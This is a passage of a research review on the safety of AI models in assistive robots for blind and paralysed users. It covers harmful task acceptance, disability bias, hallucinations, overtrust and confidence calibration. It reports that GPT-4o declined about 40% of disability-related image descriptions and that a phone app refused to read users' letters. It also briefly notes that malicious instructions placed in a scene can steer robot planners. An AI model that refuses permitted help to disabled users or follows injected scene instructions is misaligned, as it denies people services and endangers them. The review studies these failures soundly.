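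The wording mattered in other tasks too. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A safeguard that looks for the names of crimes would miss the second request. The chatbots also made fewer errors when the researchers asked them to rate acceptability as well as feasibility. They made errors on about an eighth of all tasks, compared with about a fifth when they rated only feasibility.

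Azeem and colleagues tested four language models using only text and no robot, and ran each set of questions once per model. They count a model as unsafe after a single dangerous answer. This is a sensible reason to hold back a robot, but one answer is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Companies have also since replaced all four models. The paper includes the tasks and the prompt wording, so robot makers can test the model they plan to use with the same questions, preferably many times and with photographs.

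Malicious instructions, including text or objects that someone places in the scene, could also lead the model to produce a harmful plan. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI, warns that such instructions can pass from the planner to the robot's movements.

### Different treatment because of disability

Azeem and colleagues used the first factor of the SayCan score to test for discrimination. They wrote sentences for a robot to complete, inserted descriptions of different people and compared the probabilities of the possible endings. In one sentence, the robot needs help to cook dinner and must choose between two people. GPT-3.5 gave the nondisabled person a higher probability than the disabled person whatever the disability, by an average of 0.67. The gap was 0.98 for carrying a heavy box, although only some disabilities make that hard, and deafness does not.

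GPT-3.5 also rated blind and paralysed people low on trust as work partners and chose a sad face for the robot to show when meeting them. It gave a low trust rating to people described as "mute" but not to people described as "nonspeaking", so a carer's choice of word during setup could change how the robot behaves.

By contrast, the second model, Mistral 7B, picked the disabled person for most jobs, including the heavy box. GPT-3.5 also strongly favoured disabled guests when a hotel robot had to decide whom to help with luggage. Some guests would welcome that and others would find it patronising. The direction of the bias depends on the model and the task, so a designer can't remove it with one general correction.

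Leaving disability out of the prompt would prevent some of this, but an assistive robot often needs the information. A feeding arm, for example, has to allow for a user who can't turn her head. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, measured what else changes when a prompt mentions a disability. Fifteen VLMs described 200 realistic generated images of people at work and in everyday activities. Each model described each image once after a neutral request and nine times after a request to consider that the person might have a certain type of disability, which gave 1,800 comparisons per model.

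In the paper's example, the model's neutral description is of a person working at a computer in a tidy office. After a mention of mental health disorders, the model describes the same person as withdrawn and tense, and the quiet office as a possible sign of emotional strain. The image is identical, so the added words must have caused the change. Another language model compared the descriptions and marked claims that the neutral one didn't support. Annotators with lived experience of disability checked a sample and largely agreed with its judgements.

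| Model | Added unsupported claims | Declined fully or partly | Unsupported claims after a corrective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 41.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o rarely speculated, but it often declined to give a proper description. If a robot's prompt mentions its user's disability, such a refusal could deny the user a service that other people get, such as hearing how they look before a video call. The corrective instruction almost eliminated speculation in most models, yet GPT-4o still declined 40.9% of the time. Open stereotypes were much less common than speculation, with rates below 5% for 11 of the 15 models.

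The rates are probably higher than a robot would produce in ordinary use, because Panda and colleagues asked the models to consider a disability that the picture didn't show. The audit also examined only descriptions. A planner given the description "tense and withdrawn" might postpone a meal or call a carer, but the audit didn't connect the models to a planner, so it is still unknown whether the bias would affect a robot's actions.

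### Small changes that spoil a movement

Even when a robot has the correct request and a safe plan, it can still fail at the movement itself. Fei and colleagues changed seven things in the LIBERO simulator, one at a time, and measured how often the arm still completed its task. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models they tested. The last column gives the average drop across all ten, four of which are versions of OpenVLA.

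| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average drop, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 60 points |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 30 points |
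| Wording of the request | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 25 points |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 23 points |

The two most damaging changes, a shifted camera and a different starting pose for the arm, would be routine on a wheelchair. A doorframe can knock the camera, and a carer may leave the arm folded differently after cleaning it. Ordinary control software could move the arm to a standard pose before the VLA takes over. A shifted camera is harder to correct because the robot first has to detect the shift. The fairly small drop from rewording the request is weak evidence that the model understands it, since rewording wouldn't affect a model that doesn't use the request at all.

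Adding extra objects barely affected five of the models, but moving the target object sharply reduced success. Fei and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised where the target usually stood. If so, an arm that handles clutter well could still fail when someone puts the cup on the other side of the plate.

A camera on the arm's wrist helped when the outside camera's view changed or was lost. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks after the outside camera's viewpoint changed, but a version without the wrist camera completed 16.8%. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. The wrist camera's close view is less affected by changes in the room's lighting or the outside camera, so it is a reasonable choice for an assistive arm too.

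Newer models do much better in the same simulator. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that completed 87.8% of tasks across the seven kinds of change, 2.1 points more than π0.5, the successor to π0. It completed 96.2% when the starting pose changed. These are the developers' own figures, but the results suggest that sensitivity to the starting pose, one of the two worst weaknesses of 2025, is largely gone, at least in simulation. The developers say that changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved.

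Small differences between such scores mean little, partly because researchers run the test differently. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample of the tasks, 1,506 in all, with one attempt at each. At a success rate near 85%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way. Only comparisons on real robot arms can show whether the models would keep the same ranking outside the simulator.

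Even at a success rate of 87.8%, about one task in eight fails, and the score treats a cup left on the table the same as a cup knocked onto the floor. The simulator then resets the scene for the next attempt, but *From bits to atoms* points out that a reset doesn't demonstrate physical recovery. In a home, the cup stays on the floor, and the user may have to wait for someone to come and pick it up.

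## How do the errors affect the people who use the robot?

The harm an error does depends partly on whether the user can notice it and then stop the robot or correct it. A blind person following a guide robot may be unable to see that a description is wrong. Someone with paralysis may see a fork coming too close and be unable to stop it. A person with dementia may be unable to notice an error or respond to it.

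Errors can injure people, send them the wrong way, waste their time or take away their control over the robot. Some users come to trust a robot more than its accuracy justifies, and others stop using it.

### Wrong answers that sound right

Blind people already use VLMs every day in phone apps that describe photographs. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used one of these apps, built on GPT-4o, for two weeks in late 2024. Participants photographed whatever they wanted to know about, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. They used the app 551 times and asked 626 questions, and the researchers checked the answers against the photographs.

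The opening descriptions were good, and 91.8% contained no hallucination. The app did much worse on questions, answering 22.2% of requests incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. For questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one hallucination, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a medicine dose of 100 milligrams instead of 200. Someone who can't read the box would find either dose plausible.

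A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong dose, but it still leaves the person without the information. The app refused to read the names and addresses on some participants' letters, yet it read out other participants' salary details in full.

The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, but people still used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens. The study documents wrong answers about doses, but it does not document anyone taking a wrong dose.

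Participants nevertheless gave the app average ratings of 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. Fewer than 7% of the trust ratings were in the bottom two categories. Low satisfaction scores often came from people who already knew something about the right answer. One participant gave the lowest score after the app misread an airline seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. The score would probably have been higher if the participant had not noticed the mistake, so good ratings are weak evidence that a tool is accurate.

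All 20 participants had used similar apps before, and newcomers might be less cautious. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) appears to be an early report on 60 uses from the same study. One participant in that report "never fully trusted the app" because human descriptions had proved more accurate. The error rates are for a 2024 model, and a current model may make fewer errors.

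### How blind users check an answer

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied Be My AI, a feature of the phone app Be My Eyes that answers questions about photographs. Eleven blind people tried it on five tasks at the University of Maryland, used it for ten days in their daily lives and then discussed what had happened. The researchers collected 418 conversations, 363 of them from daily life.

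Participants often caught an error because the answer contradicted something they knew. When the app gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad, one woman knew the salad couldn't be that old. Participants noticed other errors when they tried to act on the answer. But some accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

Users in the study reported success in 286 short conversations and failure in 53, while 24 long ones had mixed results. Because the users themselves judged success, a conversation that ended with an undetected error could count as a success.

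Taking another photograph solved 66% of the cases in which the first had missed the information or made it unreadable. It can't help someone who doesn't know that the first answer was wrong. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite interviews in which blind people said they checked answers with their other senses or asked a sighted person.

Users may not notice an AI error by touch if they trust the app more than their own hands. ZDNet Korea's *AI가 시각장애인 'DIY 설명서' 읽어주면 절반은 틀린다*, a news article about the Stony Brook University paper *Lost in Instructions*, describes seven blind people who used AI tools to assemble or set up household products. One participant kept feeling a device for a nonexistent button that the AI had described, and assumed they had missed it.

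The researchers found hallucinations in 64% of the AI responses. One of the seven participants (14%) completed one of the four tasks, and nobody completed the other three, even with four times as long as a sighted person needed. The tools also changed their names for parts, calling the same part a "rectangular mesh", then a "shelf", then a "black panel". Even when participants asked for descriptions of what they could feel, about 80% of the responses relied on colours, labels or diagrams.

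The Stony Brook team also interviewed 15 other blind people, and 12 of them described switching to a second app when the first gave an incomplete or confusing answer. Two trusted an answer only if both apps agreed. Checking a second app is sensible, but it can miss errors because similar models can make the same mistake, as the chair-counting tests showed. Be My AI and Seeing AI, two of the apps the interviewees used most, both rely on models like GPT-4V, according to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues.

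### Time lost to correct answers

Even accurate answers can take too long to be useful. *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short* (Robinson, 2026), the University of Maryland's own account of the Be My AI study from October 2026, describes a man who wanted to know whether his sausages were brown. He photographed the pan about four times, and Be My AI described the remaining pink spots, but he wanted advice such as to stir and wait five minutes.

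Be My AI starts every conversation with a general description of the photograph, before the user can ask anything. More than half of the participants considered this a serious limitation. In a typical diary conversation, the app's replies totalled 160 words, against the user's ten. Hayamizu and colleagues assumed a speaking rate of 2.5 words a second when they simulated their guide robot. At that rate, the app's replies would last about a minute, and the simulated robot, moving at 0.3 metres a second, would walk 19 metres in that time. Many blind people set their screen readers to speak faster, which would shorten the wait.

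### From a phone to a robot that moves

A guide robot may already be leading the user forward when it speaks, whereas a phone user can stand still, choose when to ask and decide what to do with the answer. The robot's user can't touch a kerb five metres ahead to check a description, and may not have time to consult a second app.

The phone studies also took place mostly in situations where errors were unlikely to do much harm. In the Be My AI diaries, 87.9% of conversations happened in familiar environments, and people weren't in a hurry in 84.8%. According to its terms, the app is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid". Even so, nearly 10% of the conversations included questions about where an object was or which way it faced.

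The error rates don't transfer directly to a guide robot, because many of the phone questions concerned packaging and the users had to aim the camera themselves. A guide robot usually also has separate software for avoiding obstacles, so it can describe a corridor wrongly and still steer through it safely. The user can also compare what the robot says with how it moves. If it announces a left turn and then walks straight on, the user knows that something is wrong, though not whether the mistake was in the words or the movement.

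### A guide robot steered by a person

Hayamizu and colleagues tested their talking robot dog at the State University of New York at Binghamton with legally blind people aged 40 to 68, two of whom had used guide dogs. Each participant asked to go to a conference room and followed the robot there through a large office area under three conditions. In the first, the robot spoke only beforehand, to agree on the destination. In the second, it described the surroundings during the walk, such as a corridor or a door ahead. In the third, it also explained the possible routes before setting off, including the travel time and the number of doors.

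Participants rated six statements after each condition, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Speech before the walk only | Surroundings | Surroundings and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with the robot is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot helps compared with no aid | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| The robot helps compared with other aids | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
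| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| Communication is easy | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| I prefer a guide dog to the robot | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

The paper lists seven participants, but these averages fit only six. Seven whole-number ratings can average 4.29 or 4.43, but not 4.33. The researchers excluded one person who didn't meet the vision requirement, which probably explains the difference. With six raters, a change of one point by one person moves an average by 0.17, so the lower safety score in the third condition reflects a total difference of one point.

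In the last row, Hayamizu and colleagues present 3.67 as the strongest preference for the robot, but a higher score on the statement as worded means a stronger preference for a real dog. They may have reversed the scores before averaging, though they don't mention it. Until they clarify this, the row can't support a claim that people prefer the robot.

In this Wizard-of-Oz study, an expert operator steered the robot for safety. The researchers reasonably argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between ways of speaking. But it changes what the safety scores mean, because participants were rating a robot steered by a person. The study also wasn't designed to measure what people do when the robot gives them wrong information.

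In a separate simulated test, the researchers measured whether the robot would understand where someone wanted to go. They asked 16 university students to imagine being visually impaired and to suggest destinations with reasons, such as a water fountain for someone who wants a drink. This produced 77 usable requests. GPT-4 then played the blind user and avoided naming the destination unless the robot asked. The system chose an acceptable destination for 73 of the 77 requests (94.8%). When the researchers randomly altered about 30% of the characters in the user's words to imitate speech-recognition errors, accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points (four requests).

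A blind user can catch many of these mistakes because the robot names the destination before it sets off. GPT-4 is a poor substitute for a real user here, though, because real users get tired, distracted or lost.

The simulation also tested whether describing the routes saves time. For three kinds of request, the descriptions added about 31 words but led the simulated user to choose closer destinations, which cut the total time from 277 to 230 seconds. Most of the saving comes from the robot's slow pace of 0.3 metres a second. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.2 metres a second, the descriptions would save about 3 seconds.

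### Confident wording and overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies. The participants who accepted wrong readings of their microwave panels did this in a small way. A guide robot can encourage overtrust by sounding certain whether or not it is right.

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested how a robot dog's spoken explanations affect trust. The robot steered itself along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. A detector identified objects, and a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) turned the results into comments meant to be at most eight words long. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 were sighted and wore eye masks.

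Each participant walked two routes under three conditions. The robot either described obstacles every three seconds, described obstacles and its planned route every three seconds, or described both every two seconds using a longer record of what the camera had detected. Trust averaged 3.81 out of 5 when the robot described both every three seconds and 3.49 when it described both every two seconds. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063). Satisfaction with the explanations differed more clearly, at 3.74 and 3.26.

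In both conditions that included the planned route, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and one sighted participant was less satisfied after noticing that its words didn't match its movement. Some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams, which the detector couldn't recognise. The robot also had no information about how much space its user needed, so a path that was clear for the robot could be too narrow for the person beside it.

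The slower version with route information received the highest average trust, despite the false turns. Both participants who were blind or visually impaired praised the robot's definite wording. One said the robot "knew what it was talking about, it wasn't guessing", and the other said it "seemed to want me to be safe". A language model can sound just as certain about a turn that doesn't exist, and an eight-word limit leaves little room to express doubt.

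This is a warning sign of overtrust, but the experiment didn't measure overtrust directly. Measuring it would require the robot to make known mistakes, with safeguards in place, while researchers recorded whether people followed it. Young and colleagues found a very strong correlation between trust and satisfaction with the explanations (r = 0.949). This doesn't prove that better explanations create trust, because each person gave both ratings after the same walk, and a collision could lower both.

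Designers can't assume that blindfolded people react like blind people. Some sighted participants found the more frequent comments excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report being overloaded. This difference is only a possibility, because two people are too few to confirm it.

### Learning to work with the robot

Some errors come from poor coordination between the person and the robot, and practice can reduce these. In *CANINE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a camera on the user's chest to record attempts to get through a doorway with a robot dog. A VLM described the images, and a language model suggested what had gone wrong and how to correct it, for instance by standing closer to the door before reaching for the handle.

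Twenty blindfolded sighted people took part in the main experiment. Those who received the coaching opened the door in 11.1 seconds on average, compared with 14.5 seconds for those who had general instructions. A totally blind 70-year-old man went from 22.4 to 9.1 seconds, although practice alone might explain some of the improvement.

He also wanted to be able to pause, replay and skip the feedback. A user who is listening to traffic may miss a spoken warning or remember only half of it. A replay button would help with that, but it would not correct false information. The coaching system can misdiagnose a mistake, and Yu and colleagues still needed a person to supervise physical safety.

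### Seeing the error and being unable to stop it

A person who can't move their arms may see immediately that a feeding robot has made a mistake, but they still need a way to respond. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested how well users could recover from such problems outside a laboratory. With their robot, the user taps a piece of food on a camera image, and software outlines it and chooses how to skewer it. The robot doesn't use a VLM, so the study provides little evidence about a VLM's error rate. It is still useful evidence about recovery, because a VLM-controlled arm will also drop food and misjudge where a face is.

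The researchers worked with two co-authors who had quadriplegia. With one of them, they listed what might go wrong during a meal. The robot might fail to pick up the food or stop too far from the face. The user might cough, get drawn into a conversation or press the wrong button. Background noise might stop voice control from working.

Five people with motor impairments and a co-author, Jonathan Ko, then each used the robot to eat a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. The interventions in the table include physical help, such as moving the plate, and software help, such as restarting a program.

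| User | Control method | Bites eaten | Median time per bite | Problems the user resolved | Researcher interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Voice | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | Stylus | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | Stylus | 31 | 1 min 0 s | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | Touch | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | Touch | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 5 | 1 |
| Ko | Mouth joystick | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 3 | 2 |

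The users resolved 47 problems themselves, and the researchers intervened 24 times, or about once every six bites. P4's total of 22 is high partly because full-screen pop-ups kept interrupting the control app. The table's counts work out to P1 resolving 89% of their problems and P2 17%. The paper's text gives 16% for P1 and 88% for P2, apparently because the two figures were swapped.

Based on these numbers, recovery is possible, but most of these users couldn't yet have eaten a meal alone without trouble. Individual users varied widely around the average, with P2 needing ten interventions and P5 only one.

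The robot was slow for everyone. A person without a disability takes about 18 to 30 seconds per bite. P1 also used the software before an update made the robot faster. People who controlled the arm by voice or with a mouth joystick also couldn't use these controls while talking or chewing. A spoken "stop" is therefore a poor emergency control for a feeding robot, and the researchers mounted a separate stop button within each user's reach.

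### Ten meals at home

Ko later used the robot at home for ten meals over five days, where conditions were less predictable. Light reflecting off his forehead made the software detect a face in the wrong place, so a caregiver put a cap on him. Under some lighting, face detection was so unreliable that he didn't want the arm "nearing my eyes" and wouldn't let it approach by itself.

He could still eat because the app let him move the arm directly. At first this took many separate commands. Then he worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he needed only one button. The researchers hadn't anticipated this solution, but their controls were flexible enough for him to find it.

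Transport had also damaged the camera's mounting, and the fork sometimes landed off-centre. The distance between the camera and the plate varied by about 10 centimetres from meal to meal, so even an error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in the camera's angle could shift the fork by 5 millimetres, enough to make food roll away. Ko sometimes let the robot position the fork above the food and then guided it down himself. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in only five of the ten meals, and delivered at least 80% by itself in six.

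Being able to take over made these failures less frustrating. Ko said he would have been annoyed if the robot had kept repeating a failed movement, but "it is within my control". In the earlier study, users rated the robot above their caregivers for control over what they ate and when. So a robot that makes more mistakes than a caregiver can still give its user more control, as long as the user can interrupt it.

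Controlling the robot this way took Ko's attention. He managed to eat while watching television, but not while working, because he had to look at the robot and couldn't dictate with his mouth full. An occupational therapist judged that he had moved from complete dependence on help to needing someone on standby. Researchers were present at every meal, so the trial doesn't show how he would have managed with only a caregiver present.

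### When the user may be unable to notice or intervene

None of these studies reports a participant with dementia, so they provide no direct evidence about how such a person would cope with a robot's errors. The results from blind people and people with paralysis are a poor substitute, because those participants could remember what they had asked for, compare it with what happened and choose a response.

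Someone with dementia may forget that they asked for chicken and so have no reason to object when the robot offers potato. They may not recognise the robot's arm, or may remember that there is a stop button but not where it is. The FEAST robot treats ten seconds without a button press as agreement, which would be risky here because the person could be confused. But abilities vary widely, and someone in the early stages might use the robot without difficulty.

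If a user can't recover from errors alone, a caregiver would have to handle the kinds of problems that participants in the feeding study resolved themselves. The robot might still make meals more pleasant, but it would save the caregiver little time. A fair test would have to include people with dementia and record how often someone else stepped in, because a satisfaction survey could miss errors that the user didn't notice or remember.

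### Injuries

Young and colleagues documented collisions in their hallway but described them as minor and didn't report any injuries from them. The wrong medicine doses and Ko's concern about his eyes are documented as risks rather than injuries.

Small trials can't establish that injuries are rare. Even if none of the 137 bites in the first feeding study hurt anyone, the true injury rate could be as high as about 2.2% per bite (roughly 3 divided by 137), at the 95% confidence level and assuming the bites were independent. At 90 bites a day, that would mean about two injuries daily, though the true rate may be far lower.

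Research trials can also miss injuries that would happen in ordinary use. During the campus meals, one researcher watched the software and could shut it down. The Binghamton operator steered the robot dog to prevent accidents. These precautions were proper, but they mean a trial without injuries doesn't show what would happen if no researchers were there. Records of robots in daily use would be better evidence if they included both the number of injuries and the amount of use, which are needed to calculate an injury rate.

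### Giving up

People may abandon a task, use the robot only for some activities, or stop using it entirely. In the phone studies, one Be My AI user gave up after taking three photographs of a razor box without capturing the instructions. Some of the people interviewed at Stony Brook gave up on tasks when their apps kept contradicting each other.

Ko expected to use the feeding robot selectively. It handled pizza well but not ramen, and he preferred it at dinner, when he had time. His caregivers worried that it limited his diet, and one said they fed him themselves when he was in a hurry.

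Few of the commercial feeding robots of the last two decades are still on sale. Nanavati and colleagues suggest that fixed movements, which led to missed or dropped food and neck strain, may be part of the reason. But a product's discontinuation doesn't show how many owners had stopped using it, and trials of five days to two weeks are too short to measure long-term abandonment. Ko thought that whether he kept using the robot might also depend on his caregivers. If it took too long to set up, he expected them to offer to feed him instead, and he thought "that would be reasonable".

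## Can the robot tell when it is unsure and ask for help?

Many errors would do little harm if the robot stopped and asked before acting. To do that, it needs a confidence score that is higher when the model is more likely to be right, and a rule for deciding from that score when to ask. VLMs provide several such scores, but most are less informative than they appear. Conformal prediction can turn even a poor score into a rule with a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee applies only on average across all requests and holds only if somebody can answer the robot's question.

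### Two ways to judge a confidence score

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) expresses calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its success rate, as a formula:

P(success | confidence = c) = c, for every c

Researchers usually measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and it is zero when average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

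A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a robot can tell when to ask for help. If a feeding arm is right on 90% of bites and reports 90% confidence for every one, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong bites. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

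### Asking the model for a percentage

The easiest signal to get is stated confidence, a percentage that the prompt tells the model to add to its answer. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) tested this on thirteen sets of picture questions, mostly mathematics and logic. The open model Qwen3-VL-4B had an ECE of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.524, and a version twice the size was hardly better (0.401 and 0.553).

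They then trained the models to give separate confidence scores for perception and reasoning, penalizing the squared gap between confidence and correctness. The smaller model's ECE fell to 0.098 and its AUROC rose to 0.763. This is a large improvement, but a wrong answer would still get a higher confidence score than a right one about one time in four.

It is also somewhat unclear what the trained score measures. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) swapped the model's description of a picture for a different one and left everything else unchanged. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases in the untrained model, compared with 82% to 90% in the model that Xiao and colleagues had trained. Confidence also did not systematically drop after the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck". Yang and colleagues argue that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning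 how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Such a score would be accurate on average but would not flag the particular plate on which the model had mistaken tofu for chicken.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Instead of a model's stated confidence, software can use the probabilities that the model computes for its answer tokens. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two signals on 100 food photographs, each with four possible names, after darkening, blurring or otherwise degrading them. The stated confidence of one small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged between 87% and 90% however the photographs were degraded. Under strong glare, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence.

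The AUROC of 0.92 on clear photographs is thin evidence because the model named 99% of them correctly, so the score depends on a single wrong answer. The evidence of failure in the dark is stronger because it involved far more errors. On very dark pictures, accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing would give, while both signals hardly changed. Ferdous also rescaled the confidence with a correction fitted on clear pictures, which helped in most conditions but worsened the ECE on the darkest pictures from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking the picture's quality before giving it to the model, and a program can measure brightness without a VLM.

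Token probabilities have another weakness in models that write out their reasoning first. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) scored several signals by how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B with and without reasoning.

| Signal | Pet breeds | Everyday photographs | Mathematics with pictures |
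|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.53 → 0.26 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

The model's final answer has usually already appeared in its reasoning, which makes the answer tokens highly probable whether or not the answer is right. Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on the everyday photographs by masking every mention of the answer in the reasoning. The ranking score for token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

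They recommend using agreement between answers to judge how sure a model is when it reasons. On pet breeds, though, agreement was only half as useful after reasoning, and accuracy fell slightly. Naming a food is more like naming a breed than solving a mathematics problem, so a feeding arm may do better to answer directly and use the answer's token probability to judge how sure it is.

On recorded robot data, a VLM can even be more confident when it is wrong. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, had three open VLMs label 34,912 camera frames from mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL was more confident when it was right, with a correlation of about 0.3. InternVL, given the longest camera histories, was more confident when it was wrong (about −0.5), but adding motion and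 laser data made that correlation slightly positive. A confidence threshold chosen for one set of sensors could therefore make a robot with different sensors ask for help more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Even Qwen's confidence is of limited use here, because no model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

### Disagreement and refusal

Checking whether repeated answers agree works with closed models, whose makers may not release token probabilities. The software has to group answers by meaning, so that "chicken" and "a piece of chicken" count as the same. It also needs several answers per question, which takes more computation, although the model can generate them in parallel. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that combining repeated answers with the model's stated confidence can help, but that prompting alone does not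 reliably fix overconfidence. Sampling cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time, as with the miscounted chairs.

Developers can also train a model to abstain by replying that it can't tell. A high abstention rate means little by itself, because a model can easily achieve one by abstaining too often. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the model LLaVA flagged 96.7% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but also almost all of the answerable ones. A feeding arm built on it would rarely offer the user a bite. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a stricter score, which requires the model to answer a solvable question and also abstain on an altered version of it, such as one with the right answer missing from the options.

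*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) raises two further problems. Many tests ask the model outright whether a question can be answered, which is a hint that a user asking for chicken won't give. Edits to test pictures can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. In one older test, whose makers blanked out cells in tables, a program that saw the image but not the question could identify the unanswerable items more than 99% of the time. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines how refusals change with the instructions and with later training. A robot maker would want to repeat that check after every change of prompt or model.

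*CalVLA* (2026) points out that a VLA trained to imitate demonstrated movements doesn't learn whether its attempt will succeed, so the arm can continue with high confidence after missing the food. *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a separate model to estimate success from the images and joint positions so far. This separate model learns only from successful demonstrations, so developers don't have to collect failures.

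### From a score to a question

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to find how low the model's probability for the right answer tends to fall, and then keeps every option above that level. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated. The "split" version works as follows, with an error target ε of 5%.

1. Set aside n = 99 requests that played no part in training the model, each with its right answer.
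2. Give each one a nonconformity score, s = 1 − p(right answer). If the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95.
4. For a new request, keep every option whose score 1 − p is at most q.

If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 examples and no scores tie, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The right answer stays in the set exactly when its score is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99, which means its rank is 95 or lower. The probability of this is 95%, however good the model is.

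Suppose q is 0.85, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A user asks for chicken from a plate that holds a chicken thigh, nuggets and potato. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to the thigh, 0.38 to the nuggets and 0.07 to the potato, two options remain and the robot asks "thigh or nugget?" If the thigh gets 0.92, only the thigh remains and the robot picks it up.

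The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the designer might have collected. The true coverage for any one set follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, so nine times in ten it lies between about 91% and 98%.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to robot planning in a method called KnowNo. A language model receives the request and a written description of the scene, and proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", labels the options A to E, and reads the model's probability for each letter. It uses letters instead of full sentences because longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities.

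The researchers used a calibration set of 400 examples and tightened the threshold so that only 1% of such sets would miss the target. For tasks with several steps, they scored each calibration sequence by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

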